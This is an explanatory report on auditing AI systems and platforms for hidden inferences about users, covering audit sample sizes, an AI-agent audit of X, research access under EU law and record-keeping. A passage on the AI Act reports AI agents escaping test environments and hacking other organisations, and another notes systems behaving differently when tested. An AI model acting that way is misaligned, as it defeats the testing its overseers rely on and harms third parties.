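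### How many accounts a small effect needs

Suppose that 5 per cent of ordinary accounts at the chatbot company get an offer for prams, and that hinting at a pregnancy raises this to 6 per cent. The number of accounts needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 0.05 and 0.06. The value of *z*₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The value of *z*₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. So

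*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

If the investigators test twenty traits with a Bonferroni correction, *z*₁ rises to 3.02 and *n* to about 15,500. Detecting larger effects takes far fewer accounts, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

| Rise to detect | Accounts per group, one trait | Accounts per group, twenty traits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,150 | 15,500 |
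| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 4,200 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 820 |

By comparison, the study of ChatGPT's first ads had 91 accounts in all.

These figures assume independent observations, and repeated conversations from one account are not independent. They still add something. If ρ is the correlation between two conversations from the same account, *m* conversations are worth

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty conversations are worth about 8.5. The investigators would then need about 960 accounts per group instead of 8,150, and 48,000 conversations. Even with unlimited conversations they could not manage with fewer than 815 accounts. Some researchers avoid the problem altogether. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, used each fake account only once so that nothing carried over from one run to the next.

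Twenty separate experiments with a shared comparison group would need 21 × 15,500, or about 325,000 accounts. A design that needs fewer accounts gives each one a random half of the twenty traits, so that every trait divides the same 31,000 accounts into two groups. Some accounts would combine traits implausibly, such as a pregnant pensioner, and the design measures each trait's average effect, which can hide large variation. Testing a thousand systems this way would still take 31 million accounts per round. If the investigators looked only for rises from 5 to 10 per cent, they would need about 1.6 million. Outside testing of so many systems is therefore realistic only for large effects.

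An experiment also needs to finish before the operator updates the model. If the model changes halfway through, random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but the result describes an average of two versions. Operators do not always announce changes, so a way to detect them would help. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified the model behind a chatbot with 98 per cent accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. They also tested whether two services were running the same hidden instructions, including instructions new to their method. With fifty conversations from each service, a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching pair 94 per cent of the time. An investigator could use such a check to decide when to repeat the full experiment, though it would sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a change.

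Long-running agents are harder to test because each action affects what happens next. An agent that makes thirty two-way choices can follow more than a billion paths. Investigators can sample only a few of these, and a month-long run provides only one independent observation, no matter how many actions the agent takes. More money allows more runs in parallel but doesn't make each run shorter.

### What AI agents added to an audit of X

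AI can do much of the work in such experiments. The best evidence is the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, which collected over 200,000 exposures to posts in the 24 days from the US presidential election on 5 November 2024. The language model GPT-4o chose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. People spending ten seconds on each post would have needed more than 550 hours.

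The language model also kept behaviour the same within each of the 14 written personas while the age, gender or location visible to X varied. In one persona, for example, GPT-4o kept acting as someone between 30 and 49 while the profile gave a birth date of someone over 65. GPT-4o may imitate such a person badly, but it does so equally for both profiles, so its mistakes should largely cancel out in the comparison. Solarova and colleagues dealt with a related problem on TikTok by making their adults only about four years older than their minors, so that a difference in ads would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes.

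X learned the accounts' ages from their birth dates and could work out their locations from their internet addresses. The accounts didn't declare a gender, and only their display names suggested one, so the gender test comes closest to testing for undisclosed inference. However, X could have reacted to the names without assigning anyone a gender.

The researchers looked at six kinds of content, such as toxic or left-leaning posts, and calculated how much more of each kind every account saw in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. They then estimated the average effect of each of the three signals on each kind of content, which gave 18 results. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, but neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

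These averages could hide opposite effects on different personas. If a man's name raised the share of political posts by three points for a conservative persona and lowered it by three for a progressive one, the average would be zero, although X was responding to gender in both cases. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated the effects for each persona separately. Of 252 such estimates, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. For all six kinds of content, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that every effect in the set was zero.

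These results don't show which of the 26 effects are real, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They also ran only 826 of the 1,120 accounts they had planned, because many failed verification at registration. That left about 15 accounts for each combination of persona and profile, and this type of statistical test can produce too many false positives when groups are so small. A permutation test that reshuffled profiles within each persona would be a useful check.

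AI labour doesn't solve the problem of missing accounts. GPT-4o could read as many posts as the researchers could pay for, but X controlled the supply of accounts. To keep theirs running, the researchers had to disguise them as ordinary users and automate the recovery of locked accounts. All the accounts were also new, so X may have given more weight to their profiles than to those of established users.

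### Bans and criminal law

Platforms can end an investigation by closing the accounts it depends on. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers behind the Ad Observatory, a project that studied political advertising. Real volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook said that the project broke its rules on automated collection and gathered data about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose ads were public. Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the FTC, but the FTC answered that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

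The threat of prosecution in the United States has receded. In 2014, Christian Sandvig warned that sock puppet audits might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He and other researchers later took the question to court because they wanted to open fake accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. This meant the researchers' plans were legal, so the judge dismissed the case. Morosini and colleagues cite the ruling in support of their own audit, which they also discussed with a law clinic.

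They describe the ruling as allowing researchers to violate platforms' terms, which is broader than the judge's decision. The ruling does not bind other courts or stop a platform from banning researchers or suing them for breach of contract. The Supreme Court narrowed the same Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether written terms can limit access the way a password does.

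In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for AI research. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Anyone misusing a model could claim to be doing research, so the proposal would let independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers.

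For audits with fake accounts, the vouching body would have to keep the account names from the company until the test was over, because a system may behave differently when it detects a test. This secrecy makes it harder for the company to tell researchers from spammers, so the promise might work best as a right to get suspended accounts back quickly.

### Asking platforms for data in the EU

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers demand data from services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under paragraph 12, researchers, including those at non-profits, can demand data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Under paragraph 4, "vetted researchers" can demand data that is not public.

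The second right is the important one for hidden inference. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, lists the profiling of individual users among the data researchers might request. With this data, outsiders could examine stored labels for many people without suing anyone.

The conditions are demanding. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" such as harm to fundamental rights or elections, and publish their results free of charge. Bruns adds that they must be free of commercial interests, meet formal data-security standards and apply separately for each platform. They also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues to help them, but Weller considered the catalogues published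 so far highly superficial.

The national regulator in the platform's home country, which for most platforms is Ireland, makes the decision. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, and the dispute may go to mediation before the platform shares any data, according to the law firm Matheson.

Few if any researchers have got that far. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) recounts how one team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator refused the application on five of seven criteria, including the team's status as researchers and its independence from commercial interests. By 19 May, regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had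 not yet approved any.

Two weeks before Weller, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. This conflicts with Weller's account, which is more recent and addresses approvals directly, so AlgorithmWatch may have applied for the data but not yet received it.

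Enforcement has begun for the Act as a whole. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher-access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the Act themselves (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so a researcher whom a platform ignores may have to wait for the regulator to act.

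The right will soon extend to the chatbot ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of its ads, which researchers could search for targeting connected with politics or health, as campaigners did with X's archive.

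It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation is based on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers could ask how ChatGPT selects its sources but perhaps not what its memory has inferred about users.

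### The AI Act's rules on inference

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This second ban has narrow exceptions, such as labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

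Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation where it is still legal have had to inform the people exposed to it, with some exemptions for police. The Act also treats emotion recognition and categorisation by sensitive traits as high-risk uses with heavier obligations, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed those heavier obligations. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers the new transparency duties and the revised timetable.

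A European mall that ran the Canadian directories today would have to tell shoppers that the screens were estimating their age and gender. It is less clear whether TikTok would have to tell users about its face model, because the Act exempts categorisation that is a strictly necessary part of another service, and its preamble gives photo filters on social networks as a possible example. But TikTok's model ran even when the user had selected no filter, which makes the exemption harder to claim.

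Neither rule covers inferences from text, because the AI Act defines both practices by their use of biometric data. A chatbot could infer from typed messages that a user was depressed, gay or pregnant without being subject to either rule. The GDPR would still give the user some protection, but investigators could not rely on the AI Act's specific duty to inform.

The Act's other relevant part covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce this part since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It could use these powers to give outside experts the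 white-box access that companies rarely grant. But the providers' duties are mostly about documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risks. A hidden profile of users would not necessarily breach any of them, and a privacy regulator would often have the stronger case.

The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern AI agents that escaped testing, not profiling. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing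 the replies.

The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that happened during testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If it does not, the Commission may have little power over models that companies use only for their own research, which outside tests cannot reach either.

### An independent check, or a reason to demand records?

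People who accept this evidence can still disagree about the purpose of outside testing. One view is that it could become a permanent check that expands as more AI labour becomes available. Cen and Alur point out that a black-box test does not depend on how a system works, so auditors can use the same test on many systems and need not rewrite it when a developer changes a system's training. They can run it continually, and on situations that have not yet arisen. AI agents could operate the accounts, invent new signs of a trait and score the answers. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators could run standard groups of such agents to produce reproducible evidence.

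A test of this kind also doesn't rely on the company being honest or understanding its own practices. Mappedin could not explain why it had stored shoppers' facial data, and Google withheld relevant logs despite court orders. Each round of testing doesn't have to be very sensitive to deter a company. If a quarterly audit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a practice, and the rounds are independent, the chance of detecting it within a year is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent.

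On the other view, outside tests are useful only for prompting a demand for the company's records, and only if someone can compel the company to hand them over. Outputs alone cannot rule out a proxy or show what a company stored. In *Brown v. Google*, for example, the evidence of an inference came from Google's logs, not the browser's traffic.

False alarms strengthen this argument. Suppose auditors test a thousand systems for twenty traits each, and 200 of the 20,000 combinations involve a real response. With 80 per cent power, the auditors find 160 of them. At the 5 per cent level they also get 990 false alarms from the other 19,800, so only 14 per cent of their findings are correct. At the stricter 0.25 per cent threshold for twenty traits, about 50 false alarms remain and 76 per cent of the findings are correct. A regulator could reasonably open a file based on such a finding, but nobody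 should publish it as an accusation.

However, the word "only" is too strong. Without a court order, LinkedIn withdrew a targeting option after a complaint, GoPuff removed screen-recording code after researchers reported it, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Grok removed trackers while a study was still under way. These cases all concerned collection, sharing or targeting options, which outsiders could observe directly. The second view is closer to the truth for claims that a system inferred and kept a sensitive trait, increasingly so as agents run for longer and more models stay inside companies.

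### What companies would have to keep

Both approaches fail if the evidence has disappeared by the time anyone asks for it. Companies would have to retain three kinds of material.

The first is the system, in each version that people used: the model, its hidden instructions, its filters and its memory settings. With a saved version, an investigator could reset the system and run it again with a different signal, which outsiders cannot do with a live service. To test a past version, the investigator would also need the company to restore the data the system was using at the time, such as the ads competing for space.

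The second is logs, which should record the time, version, input, any internal scores and output for each response. An agent's log should also include its actions and the information available to it at each step. Otherwise, an investigator who learned that an agent had steered a user away from a job could not tell whether it did so because it had inferred a pregnancy or because of the salary.

Third, companies would have to keep profile data, including memories, ad categories and scores, as it stood at the time. They would also have to record what each entry was based on, as in ChatGPT's older files, which linked each memory to a message. A complete list of the fields in use is just as important, because without it the company's engineers may be unable to find the data, as Facebook's testimony suggested.

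Keeping all this for everyone would create a large store of sensitive information, and the GDPR requires organisations not to keep personal data longer than necessary. But if a company deletes its logs quickly, they may be gone before outsiders get an answer to a request for access. The researchers who applied for TikTok's data waited 114 days for a refusal, by which time a log kept for only 90 days would have been deleted.

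Fake accounts could partly solve this problem, because records of invented people expose nobody. Before a test, auditors could give a regulator a sealed list of their fake accounts. The company would keep full records of all accounts for a limited period that outlasts the test. The regulator would then open the list so that the company could keep those accounts' records and delete the rest on schedule. Investigators could compare the outputs they had seen with the scores, memories and versions behind them, but they would still need real users' records to learn how common an inference was.
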